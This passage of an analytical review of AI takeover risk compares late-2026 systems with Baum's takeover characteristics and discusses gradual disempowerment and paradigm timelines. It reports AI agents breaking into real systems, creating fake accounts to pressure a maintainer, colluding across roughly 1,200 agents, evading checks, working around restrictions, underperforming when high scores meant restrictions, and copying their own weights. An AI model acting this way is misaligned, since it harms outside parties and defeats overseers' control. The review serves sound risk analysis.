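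In late 2025, Patel expected companies to announce partial forms of continual learning in 2026, and human-level learning to take another five to ten years. He now expects advanced AI sooner, but in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) he maintains that models are less productive because they lack some learning abilities.

Fixed weights would probably not stop a takeover attempt that lasted a few days, because an agent could keep what it learned in its context and share notes with its copies. Fixed weights could be a decisive weakness in a contest that lasted months against people who kept changing their defences, if success required skills that notes could not convey. The system might retrain itself, but it would need enough computing power and would risk damaging abilities it already had. The limit would matter least in a gradual takeover, because developers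 would retrain the systems for commercial reasons.

Solving the problem would also remove a safeguard. Unlike people, copies of an AI could combine what each had learned in a different job, and Patel thinks such a system might quickly become superintelligent in practice. Safety testing would also become harder. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) points out that every benchmark result, security review and outside approval applies to a particular set of weights. If those weights keep changing after release, the tests no longer describe the system people are using.

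## Which takeover abilities current systems show

The risk of takeover can be judged from theories about what deep learning cannot do, or from what current systems can do. Baum took the second approach, comparing the LLMs of 2023 and 2024 with seven characteristics a takeover might require. He noted that the same method would work for any AI system, and repeating it with the systems of late 2026 gives a less reassuring result. Systems now strategize much better on tasks with clear goals, but this ability remains largely untested against alert opponents. Another of the seven characteristics is having dangerous goals, which is a separate question from what a system can do. The other five have all changed, but by different amounts.

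### Intelligence amplification

Baum found that LLMs could improve themselves only in narrow areas. He would see cause for serious concern if existing LLMs did most of the cutting-edge work on new ones.

The most detailed evidence on whether AI speeds up AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks studying the company. They examined test results for released and unreleased models, data on computing power and staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. METR tentatively estimated that help from AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the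 acceleration.

These figures allow a rough version of Baum's test. If the old pace was 1 and the new pace is 2, and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, then AI contributes 0.8 out of 2, or 40 per cent of current progress. In general, for a speed-up of s,

$$\text{AI's share}=\frac{0.8\,(s-1)}{s}$$

The answer depends heavily on s, which METR could not estimate precisely. Its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and the figure fell to 1.4 when it included models from other companies.

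| Speed-up | AI's share of current progress |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | 7% |
| 1.4 | 23% |
| 2.0 | 40% |
| 2.9 | 52% |

AI's share is above half only in the highest estimate. The calculation is crude because it holds the 80 per cent fixed and leaves out any help AI was already giving in the earlier period. It suggests AI does a substantial part of the work at Anthropic, but probably not yet most of it.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence the team found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. Anthropic's own estimate was similar but more cautious. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company told the public in August that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In a private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and said this was more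 likely too high than too low, but that a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in that version.

Staff are poor judges of how much AI speeds up their work. METR (2025) tested the AI tools of early 2025 and found that software developers took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI, although they believed it was making them faster. Today's tools are far better, so the 19 per cent figure is out of date, but the gap between belief and measurement is still a reason to be cautious about staff impressions. METR's new estimate of the speed-up is less affected by this problem because it uses benchmark results. It is harder to measure how much of the speed-up is due to AI.

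By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found no significant acceleration of the company's AI research and development as a whole. AI was automating some parts, but people remained involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) adds that AI wrote most of the production code at Google DeepMind, but that a person still needed to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes.

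On 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) explains the term as AI helping scientists to design, train, debug and improve its successors. This is a much weaker claim than saying that AI builds its successors by itself.

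On the weaker definition, AI could help a lot with parts of the work and still have little effect on the whole. Suppose that writing code takes a fifth of a research team's time and AI makes it ten times as fast. If the rest of the work takes as long as before, the whole project goes only about 22 per cent faster. Even so, "a major factor" and "no significant acceleration" are hard to reconcile fully. The October finding deserves more weight because it comes from a formal assessment, while the other claim is an executive's remark about his company's success. The situation may also have changed in the weeks between the two statements.

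Progress across the industry has been fast, but it has not clearly accelerated recently. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index. The best score has risen by a steady 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, while models without reasoning training improved by only 6 points a year. If AI assistance were already doubling the pace of progress everywhere, the best score should have started rising faster. Anthropic may therefore be an exception, or the effect may be too recent to show.

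The remaining gap is that people still choose the research directions, allocate the computing power and decide what to build, though this may not last long. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, extrapolates from this that full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away, but acknowledges that the estimates could be wrong or bottlenecks could appear. The extrapolation is weak evidence about the date because it depends on a short trend at one company. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. This finding bears directly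 on Baum's advice to watch for warning signs.

### Hacking

Baum regarded the LLMs of 2024 as tools for human hackers, and they seemed unable to carry out hacking operations on their own. In the summer of 2026, several models carried out such operations on their own in tests that were not supposed to involve real systems.

In one such case, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Anthropic disclosed four more cases between 30 July and 9 September and analysed them in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. During one test, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies,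 according to The Indian Express' *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026), and Meta confirmed a similar incident.

In July, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was testing Claude Mythos 5 when the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, the institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). The institute found that no harm resulted. The test shows that the model has these abilities, but not that an ordinary customer could use them, because the institute had deliberately switched off the safeguards that normally limit the model's use for hacking.

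Baum's standard for concern required a system to hack by itself and in pursuit of its own goals, such as escaping constraints or seizing computing power. The incidents largely meet the first condition but do not clearly meet the second, because Anthropic concluded that its models had been recklessly pursuing the tasks the testers set. Keeping access is also harder than gaining it. A system attempting a takeover would have to keep its access after the owners noticed, while they changed passwords, disconnected machines and called for help. None of these incidents tested whether a model could do that for long.

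### Bad containment or bad behaviour

LeCun blames the test environments. Forlini reports that he called the incidents "totally preventable" and argued that many AI companies do not understand cybersecurity. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, similarly said OpenAI's management was responsible for the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic's account partly supports them, since a proper barrier between the tests and the internet would have prevented its four incidents.

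But Anthropic did not think the faulty barrier fully explained the models' behaviour. It judged the behaviour misaligned, meaning contrary to what the developers intended, because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt at concealment in those four cases, but in a separate assessment published in October it called the British incident "a severe form of dishonesty".

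Both explanations can be true, because bad containment let the models reach real systems, where they then behaved badly. But the explanations lead to different predictions. If a model attacks only because the task looks like an exercise, telling it that the target is real should make it stop. The UK AI Security Institute replayed its scenario and told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The model attacked just as often, although when asked separately it often answered that such an attack would be harmful.

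That result counts against LeCun's view that the agents simply did as people asked, but it is not decisive, because a model that suspects a test may think a message about a real victim is part of it. The institute's more encouraging finding, that newer Claude models attacked less often, is hard to interpret for the same reason. Those models also stated more often that they were being tested, which may be why they attacked less.

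Other cases are harder to blame on the test environment alone. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Some of this happened during Anthropic's own everyday use of the model. Anthropic described the impact as minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

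LeCun's explanation, that AI companies understand cybersecurity poorly, is less reassuring than he thinks. Forlini notes that an OpenAI safety researcher named the same problem as one of the main reasons AI may do "great harm to the world". In Seoul, 박 reports, LeCun said that developing AI is safer than building jet aircraft, provided that suitable safety standards are in place. By his own account, the companies did not have such standards that summer. Whichever explanation is right, the models were able to break in, which is what matters for a comparison of abilities.

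### Social manipulation

Baum thought LLMs showed promise at social manipulation, but that inventing facts might hold them back. Later evidence suggests this is less of a handicap than he supposed. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 LLMs discuss political issues with almost 77,000 people. Further training for persuasion made models up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and the methods that increased persuasiveness also tended to make the models' claims less accurate.

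The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), likewise found that AI-generated content can influence people as effectively as human-written content in experiments. It also describes an experiment in which training a model on people's feedback made it better at convincing them that it was right, but no more likely to be right, although nobody had intended to train it to mislead. Developers use human feedback widely, so models may develop some skill at manipulation as a side effect of being made pleasant to use.

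Some people also become attached to chatbots. Bengio and colleagues cite an OpenAI estimate that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or about a million out of 700 million, show signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. Attachment is not the same as manipulation, and most of these people would presumably not help an AI system to do harm, but a system that needed human helpers would not have to persuade everyone. Bengio and colleagues suggest that strong attachments could lead some people to try to remove restrictions on AI systems for ethical reasons.

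In the British test, a model used fake accounts to put social pressure on a real person and combined this with hacking, without a human directing each step. Evidence that models can influence institutions is still missing. Changing someone's opinion in one conversation is much easier than getting a bank, a ministry or an army to act against its own interests for months, when its staff can discuss what they hear and check it. Persuasion experiments usually measure opinions soon after a conversation, so they provide little information about this harder task.

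### Technology research

Baum found that LLMs supported human scientists but were far from developing powerful technologies by themselves. He added that the most capable research models had been custom-built from scientific data. This seemed reassuring at the time because such models would be worse at the other tasks a takeover requires.

That reassurance no longer holds, because general-purpose models produced the mathematical proofs of 2026, solved research problems in physics and designed proteins. A single system can now do original research, write software and hold a persuasive conversation. Its abilities can therefore reinforce one another, as Baum expected.

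Some of this knowledge is directly dangerous. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The immediate worry is that people will misuse the models, but a model that could guide a novice through such work would also have part of what it would need to direct the work itself.

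Physical work is the largest remaining gap. New weapons or surveillance equipment would require laboratories, materials, factories and repeated trials. An AI system could pay people to do this work or deceive them into it, as Baum's definition allows, but every extra person or delivery would make detection more likely. People also still set the problems in most of the successes of 2026. No AI system is publicly known to have chosen a technology that would give it power over people and then developed it.

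### Economic productivity

Baum expected LLMs to make at most a limited economic contribution to a takeover, because they invented facts and planned poorly, which made them unsuitable for automating a whole economy. LLM use has since spread quickly. By February 2026 at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week, according to Bengio and colleagues, although adoption probably remained below 10 per cent across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

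MirrorCode, a benchmark Epoch AI developed with METR, gives some idea of what models can do with little supervision. It lets AI work alone for weeks to rebuild real computer programs from scratch, some of them tens of thousands of lines long. Such work would once have required a team of programmers. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the best model had scored 56 per cent by July. However, code that passes every automatic test may still fail human review, as an agent's code nearly always did in a small METR trial in 2025.

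The comparisons by Hong and Naam suggest that the gap is widest in work that depends on judgement or on knowledge of a particular organisation. Many jobs also require physical tasks, so a system that could do only digital ones would still need people to repair power lines and drive lorries.

In a gradual takeover, people would also lose the ability to do the work themselves. The evidence for this is slight so far. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians who had worked with AI for three months became about 6 per cent worse at detecting tumours without it. In an experiment with 2,784 people, participants were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. The clinicians were still far from losing their ability to detect tumours, and they could presumably recover the skill with practice. The risk would be greater in an occupation where a generation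 had never learned to work without AI.

### The International AI Safety Report's conclusion

Bengio and colleagues concluded in February 2026 that, taken together, AI systems' abilities showed early signs of the capabilities relevant to loss of control, but "not at levels that would enable loss of control". To reach that level, a system would have to evade oversight, carry out long-term plans and prevent people from taking countermeasures. It would also need a tendency to use these abilities harmfully, and people would have to deploy it where it had the opportunity to do so.

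They gave several reasons, some of which events have since weakened. They argued that agents could not yet work independently for long periods because the agents lost track of their progress and failed on longer tasks. At that time, agents could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. In November, models finished the week-long tasks only about half the time, but that is still a large improvement.

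The evidence on self-copying is also dated. Models could not reliably complete steps such as passing the identity checks needed to rent computing power, although in one laboratory study a model copied what it took to be its own code and weights to new servers. The published results on such tasks came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which several generations of models have since replaced. Newer results would be especially valuable because a system that could copy itself reliably would be much harder to switch off.

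Another of their reasons has held up better. Loss of control would require a system to combine many abilities in sequence, over a long time, in the real world. In the 2026 incidents, systems combined some of these abilities, but in short episodes and without a sustained attempt to resist people. Afterwards, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* repeated the conclusion that current systems cannot cause a loss of control, but also noted recent cases of agents acting autonomously and maliciously.

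The conclusion gives limited reassurance, partly because tests may understate what models can do. Baum raised this possibility when there was less evidence for it. In some experiments, models scored lower when researchers told them that a high score would lead to restrictions on their use, and models now often recognise when they are being tested. The conclusion also covers only cases in which AI systems actively undermine human control. Bengio and colleagues treat passive loss of control, in which people come to depend on AI for important decisions, as a separate subject. The conclusion therefore applies much more to a fast takeover than to a gradual one.

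Baum's low estimate depended most on large gaps in strategizing, intelligence amplification, hacking and technology research. All four gaps have narrowed since 2024, most clearly in hacking.

| Characteristic | Baum on the LLMs of 2023–24 | Systems of late 2026 | Main gap or uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Worked only in narrow areas | About twice the earlier pace at Anthropic, with AI probably the main cause; no significant speed-up at Google | People still direct the research |
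| Strategizing | Poor even on basic tasks | Half of week-long software tasks completed | Long plans against alert opponents |
| Social manipulation | Promising but unreliable | As persuasive as people in some experiments | Lasting influence over institutions |
| Hacking | A tool for human hackers | Entry to real systems without step-by-step human direction | Keeping access against active defenders |
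| Technology research | A tool for human scientists | Original results from general-purpose models | Building and testing physical technology |
| Economic productivity | Useful but limited | Very wide use; 56% on rebuilding whole programs | Judgement, messy work and manual work |
| Dangerous goals | Possible, but hard to establish | Reckless pursuit of assigned tasks in some tests | How models behave outside tests |

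## Whether a limited system could still take over

The first premise of the argument from limits is that a takeover requires the abilities that critics say deep learning lacks. A reader could accept every limit claimed for LLMs and still doubt this premise, because a system that is bad at many things might be good enough at the few it needs to take control.

### General intelligence and the power to take control

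Baum's analysis does not use the concept of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do almost any mental task a person can, because a takeover is a matter of control. Carlsmith makes a similar choice in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), which focuses on systems that outperform the best humans at some set of tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, persuasion or military strategy. A group of smaller systems working together would also count.

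*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that AI's abilities are uneven. Models in 2024 could solve complex physics problems but could not reliably count the r's in "strawberry". The paper therefore proposes that policy should depend on whether AI has three abilities: sophisticated cyberattacks, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research. A system could have all three and still be unable to fold clothes.

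LLMs therefore do not have to become AGI to be capable of takeover. But Carlsmith's account, which *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) summarises, also requires two abilities that critics say LLMs lack. One is agentic planning, which means making and carrying out plans based on a model of the world. The other is strategic awareness, which means that this model represents with reasonable accuracy the effects of gaining and keeping power over people.

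How capable a system must be to take over depends on its starting position. Marcus argues that power is often a matter of access, and in 2023 he pointed to a start-up that had just raised $350 million to let language models operate almost any software. A system can gain access by hacking or persuasion, but people may also grant it, and the more they grant, the less strategy a takeover requires.

### Superhuman at a few things

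Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* predicts that the first society-wide dangers will come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre in all others. Its analogy is a toddler with a gun, who can still be deadly. It makes an exception for loss of control, which it says does depend on AGI. Carlsmith's account suggests that the claim about AGI is too strong, though destroying things does take less capability than controlling them.

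A system with one great strength would have to make up for its weaknesses to take control. For example, a system that is superb at breaking into computers but poor at politics could shut down a country's banks and threaten to keep them shut. To gain from the threat, it would have to choose demands that the government might meet, recognise a bluff, and stop engineers from restoring the banks while it negotiated. It could pay a human strategist for advice, but with poor judgement it would struggle to tell a good adviser from a bad one, or from one who was talking to the police. A system could fairly easily buy knowledge it lacked, but not judgement, so a lasting weakness in strategy would be a serious obstacle to taking control.

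People worry less about limited systems, which gives those systems an advantage. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) includes a fictional scenario in which the public confines general AI to special facilities but lets narrow systems drive cars and repair software without human approval. Most people in the story believe that narrow systems have no drives of their own, but many of these systems have picked up a desire to survive from imitating human behaviour. The story is not evidence that this will happen, but it illustrates how people who are confident in AI's limits could give it access that makes those limits matter less.

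### Many copies acting fast

A person with a rare skill can be in only one place, whereas a developer can run thousands of copies of a model. If each of n copies has an independent chance p of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each of 500 copies of a system has a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 99.3 per cent. This helps greatly in searching for a software flaw, where one success is enough. But if each copy has a 1 per cent chance of alerting the defenders, the chance that all 500 go unnoticed is only 0.7 per cent. Running many copies therefore helps with hacking and research but makes secrecy harder. Real copies are also less independent than this calculation assumes, because they share the same blind spots.

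The agents that broke into Hugging Face reached milestones together that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. But coordination sometimes broke down into conflict, and the agents put great effort into evading a check that they wrongly believed was part of the test.

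Speed can partly replace foresight. The agents went from their first messages to running their own code on Hugging Face's servers in about three days. OpenAI did not learn of the breach until a week after it happened, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). An agent that finishes before anybody responds doesn't have to predict the response. Shared notes can also partly make up for a single agent's lack of lasting learning. But neither speed nor notes would correct a mistaken view of the opponent that every copy shared, or make a factory or an army move faster.

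### Useful systems and gradual dependence

An AI system's ability to strategize matters least if people give up control of their own accord. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how this could happen without any AI system seeking power. They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these institutions need human work. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. If machines did the work, most people would lose their main source of income and much of their influence over what the economy produces. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would also have less reason to listen to its citizens.

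Competition would drive the process. A firm that insisted on human oversight would lose business to one that did not. People would stop training for jobs they expected to disappear, which would make those jobs harder to take back. None of this requires deception, hacking or a plan. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional, involving many AI systems, and possible at varying levels of competence.

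A gradual takeover does require AI to have a broad range of abilities, however. Kulveit and colleagues assume that machines will outcompete people in almost every role in society, including decision-making and companionship. If AI could do only nine-tenths of the work in an economy, the people who did the rest could bring everything to a halt by going on strike, and employers would have to pay them well. Permanent weaknesses in judgement, manual work and learning on the job would therefore do more to prevent a gradual takeover than an inability to scheme, because they would leave people with essential work that they could refuse to do.

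Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects to gradual scenarios in which society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition, because they include feedback that worsens the danger but none that reduces it. He compares public reactions to AI with a bank run, in which customers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and so cause it to fail, even if it was sound. People likewise respond to what they expect AI to do, so fear of losing control could produce mass movements and political conflict long before machines can replace everyone.

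This criticism is slightly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do discuss strikes, boycotts and regulation. They expect these to weaken as AI replaces workers, and companies that profit from AI to spend some of their profits on influencing laws and public opinion. Jedlička makes a good case that people would resist, but not that they would win. People who resisted would have a better chance if AI stayed limited for a long time, because they could organise while employers still needed them.

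### Noah Smith's argument and its revision

The economics blogger Noah Smith argued in Noahpinion's *LLMs are not going to destroy the human race* (2023) that LLMs could not wipe out humanity. He listed ways the species could die out fairly quickly, including nuclear war, biological weapons, mass suicide and extermination by robots, and argued that LLMs had no plausible way to cause any of them. In his view, LLMs could only talk, and only when prompted. He also argued that nobody sensible would connect missiles to a chatbot's answers, that robots did not act on text, and that any weapon recipe a chatbot knew must already be in a book or on a website.

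The remaining route to takeover was persuasion. Smith replied that cults, despots and social media already talk people into terrible acts, so if weapons were not secure against people under bad influences, they would destroy humanity sooner or later even without LLMs. Smith also argued that a rogue LLM would have to try to destroy humanity among its first misdeeds, because if it started with something smaller, such as persuading people to bet all their money on one company's shares, organisations would hear about it and be on their guard.

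Two readers objected that hardly anyone in AI safety feared the chatbots of the day, and that the worry was about the more powerful systems LLMs might lead to. Smith himself later found a larger problem with his argument. In Noahpinion's *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, written three years after the first article, he maintains that he was right about chatbots but says he missed that LLMs could write code and act as agents. When software carries out what a model writes, there is little difference between the model writing something and doing it.

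One of his newer worries is starvation. Nearly all farm machinery in rich countries depends on software, and he expects AI to write all of it fairly soon. If the software stopped working, people might no longer know how to repair it. He cites an experiment by Anthropic in which developers who used AI while learning a new programming library scored 17 per cent lower on a quiz about it than those who coded by hand. But he does not rank this danger first, because many companies build AI and people could probably ask a different system for help. His greatest fear is that a terrorist will misuse AI to create viruses, which would not be an AI takeover.

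Smith still thinks a robot uprising is some way off. To do without people, AI would have to control mining, chip-making and the manufacture of robots, and it would need a long memory. RAND, an American research organisation, also stressed physical obstacles when it looked for ways in which AI could cause human extinction. The Sociable reports that RAND's researchers found no plausible way for AI to do so through nuclear war. They concluded that AI would need four things to wipe out humanity, which Scientific American lists. A takeover is less demanding:

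| What extinction would require | Would a takeover require it? |
|---|---|
| An objective of causing extinction | No. Control could be a step towards almost any goal. |
| Control of key physical systems | Yes, but people might hand it over. |
| The ability to persuade people to help and to hide its actions | Yes for a secret attempt, but much less for a gradual one. |
| The ability to carry on without people | Not at first. Human rulers also depend on other people's work. |

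A system would also have difficulty inventing new weapons. Constantin, in *Rethinking AI*, doubts that papers and manuals contain enough information for AI to invent hardware that works at the first attempt. Experiments take time and equipment, and they might attract attention. This is a good reason to doubt a sudden takeover by newly invented machines, but it applies less to a system that gains control of existing ones.

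The Hugging Face incident also partly tested Smith's point about people being on their guard. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that OpenAI then slowed its development of frontier models while it strengthened its safeguards. People did respond, but only after the attack had succeeded. A week's delay would matter little if a takeover took a year, but it could be fatal if the takeover took three days.

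*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) discusses a more general version of this idea, that people will have several chances to intervene before a catastrophe. It gives two reasons to doubt this, that a superintelligence could make money on financial markets and that it would not need people to give it access to weapons. Both assume a system without serious limits. A system that often misjudges people would be much more likely to give itself away while they could still stop it, so limits on strategizing make each chance to intervene more valuable.

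### Baum's dilemma about goals

Baum's formula includes a system's goals as well as its ability, and some people hope that the limits of LLMs also make their goals harmless. Baum's reply, as described above, is that a system that does not understand the world probably cannot take it over, while one that does understand it may have dangerous goals.

A system could understand one small part of the world very well, but the dilemma treats understanding as something a system either has or lacks. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes an experiment in which simulated players learned a game of hide-and-seek. The hiders learned to grab movable blocks and lock them in place as barriers, and the seekers learned to use ramps to get over them. Controlling objects was not the players' primary objective, but it helped them win. They needed no human-like desire for power and no knowledge of the world outside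 the game.

The experiment shows that a narrow system can learn to acquire resources, but not that it would also pursue resources it does not understand. The players could not have tried to acquire computers outside their game. Constantin thinks that a system may need to be aware of its own existence to protect itself and gather resources robustly, and doubts that the models available when *Rethinking AI* appeared had the necessary kind of goal-seeking.

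Gradual takeover is a bigger problem for the dilemma, because the dilemma's first half assumes that a system has to win control for itself. If people hand control over, a system could run a food supply without understanding what food is for. It might keep deliveries on schedule and costs low while people in places it had stopped serving went hungry. The system's lack of understanding would then help cause the catastrophe rather than prevent it.

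Understanding the world makes dangerous goals possible but not inevitable. A system that understands people well enough to deceive them also understands what they want, and developers can try to train it to care about that.

### Flattery as evidence against power-seeking

El Louadi (2025) argues in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that the models of the time gave no sign of such dangers. By November 2025, El Louadi writes, nobody had observed sustained self-improvement, independent strategic awareness or a lethal and intractable failure of alignment. El Louadi also describes sycophancy, the tendency of models to flatter users and agree with them even when the users are wrong, as "excessive deference to human cues", which is very different from the cold pursuit of power that theorists had predicted.

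Sycophancy is some evidence that models are not openly hostile to people. It is little evidence either way about whether they might seek power, because a power-seeking system that depended on people would also have good reason to flatter them.

Sycophancy is even less reassuring if it comes from training on human feedback, which can teach a model to win approval. A model that praises a foolish plan defers to the user's mood rather than the user's needs. Transformer describes the extreme sycophancy of OpenAI's GPT-4o as arguably powerful emotional manipulation. On that view, flattery belongs with the social skills on Baum's list.

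Some of El Louadi's evidence against self-improvement has held up better than the rest. El Louadi compares rising research spending with progress on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. Annual spending grew from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, while the yearly gain in the best score fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. But scores cannot exceed 100 per cent, so gains must shrink as models approach that limit, regardless of how their other abilities change. METR later found that AI had probably sped up research at Anthropic, which is closer to the evidence El Louadi found missing, although people still direct that research.

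El Louadi would rather have governments deal with harms that are already visible, especially job losses and the concentration of computing power in a few companies. That may be sensible advice. These harms are also early stages of the gradual takeover that Kulveit and colleagues describe, so a government that dealt with them would also reduce the risk of such a takeover, whether or not it believed in that risk.

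### When good behaviour does not generalise

El Louadi also expects ordinary safety techniques to keep working, because they have already made the worst failures much rarer. This expectation is in tension with the claim that deep learning generalises poorly. If networks struggle to apply what they have learned in unfamiliar situations, they should also struggle to apply their training in honesty, restraint and obedience. A system with real power over people would be in an unfamiliar situation, because its training could only simulate having that power.

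A system may also remain skilful in a new situation but fail to pursue the goal its developers intended. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a program to run and jump through the levels of a video game to reach a coin, which was always at the far end. In new levels with the coin placed elsewhere, the program still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level. Moving the coin in a small share of the training levels made this mistake much rarer, so varied training helps when developers foresee what might change.

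Language models have shown a similar mismatch. In 2023, Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Jacob Steinhardt found that models complied with some harmful requests they normally refused if the requests were in an unusual format. The models had learned to read the format in pre-training, but their much narrower safety training had apparently not covered it.

When an agent makes a technical mistake, it often gets corrective feedback, such as a program crashing or a server rejecting a password. It gets no such feedback when it succeeds at something it should not have done. An agent that learns from results can therefore remain competent in a new situation even if it no longer behaves well there.

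The Hugging Face agents may be an example. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined in because they thought it would be useful and were generally inclined to help their peers. One researcher noted that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain this inclination, though the investigators did not test this explanation. If it is right, a habit the developers wanted led to harm in a situation they had not planned for.

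Poor generalisation therefore affects both parts of Baum's formula. Suppose it halves the chance that a system is able to take over, from 2 to 1 per cent, but triples the chance of catastrophe given that ability, from 20 to 60 per cent. The overall risk then rises from 0.4 to 0.6 per cent. If the chance of catastrophe given that ability rises only to 30 per cent, the overall risk falls to 0.3 per cent. Nobody has measured either effect. Poor generalisation is most likely to increase the overall risk where it reduces a system's power least, either because the system can check its own work, as in hacking, or because people have already put it in charge.

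## Whether a new paradigm would take long to arrive

People who find the limits of LLMs reassuring need premise 5, that nothing else will soon supply what LLMs lack. Many of them reason that dangerous AI would need a new paradigm and must therefore be far off. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, disputes that inference in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026). He grants for the sake of argument that LLMs will fall short, and asks how long a replacement would take to arrive.

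### How new it would have to be

Alexander lists the main discoveries that led to today's LLMs: neural networks in the 1950s, the multi-layer perceptron (an early network with several layers) in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022 and chain of thought in 2024. He treats the list as a family tree in which all current chatbots share a recent ancestor. The question is how far back a more capable successor would branch off.

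He thinks the successor will almost certainly use neural networks, because the brain is a neural network, and will probably use deep learning. The inference from the brain is loose, since real neurons are far more complicated than artificial ones. But the best-known critics of LLMs would also keep much of the existing technology. LeCun's alternative is a form of deep learning, and Marcus wants to combine neural networks with symbolic programs.

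### Lindy's law

Alexander estimates the wait using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably continue. He illustrates it in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026) with a geyser. If you visit a geyser that last erupted 100,000 years ago, an eruption in the next hour is very unlikely, because you would have had to arrive at the very end of an enormous gap. If it last erupted ten minutes ago, an eruption within the hour is quite likely. If you know nothing else about geysers, your median estimate of the remaining wait should be the time since the last eruption.

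The version of the law behind Alexander's figures assumes that the chance of a paradigm lasting at least L years is proportional to 1/L. A paradigm that has already lasted T years then has a chance of T/(T + t) of lasting another t years. The chance that a successor arrives within t years is therefore

$$P=1-\frac{T}{T+t}=\frac{t}{T+t}$$

The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so the chance of an equally important successor within three years is 3/12, or 25 per cent, and within nine years it is 9/18, or 50 per cent. Deep learning was 16 years old, which gives 25 per cent within a little over five years. The same formula can be applied to the other dates on the list:

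| Most recent comparable discovery | Age in 2026 | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought (2024) | 2 years | 8 months | 2 years | 6 years |
| Transformer (2017) | 9 years | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 years | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |
| Multi-layer perceptron (1967) | 59 years | 20 years | 59 years | 177 years |

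Alexander concludes that even people who think general AI requires another discovery as big as the transformer or deep learning should put the chance of one within three to five years at 25 per cent. Many people who expect LLMs to lead to general AI think it will take about that long. The formula also gives a 25 per cent chance that the transformer's successor will take more than 27 years to arrive.

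### How far to trust the estimate

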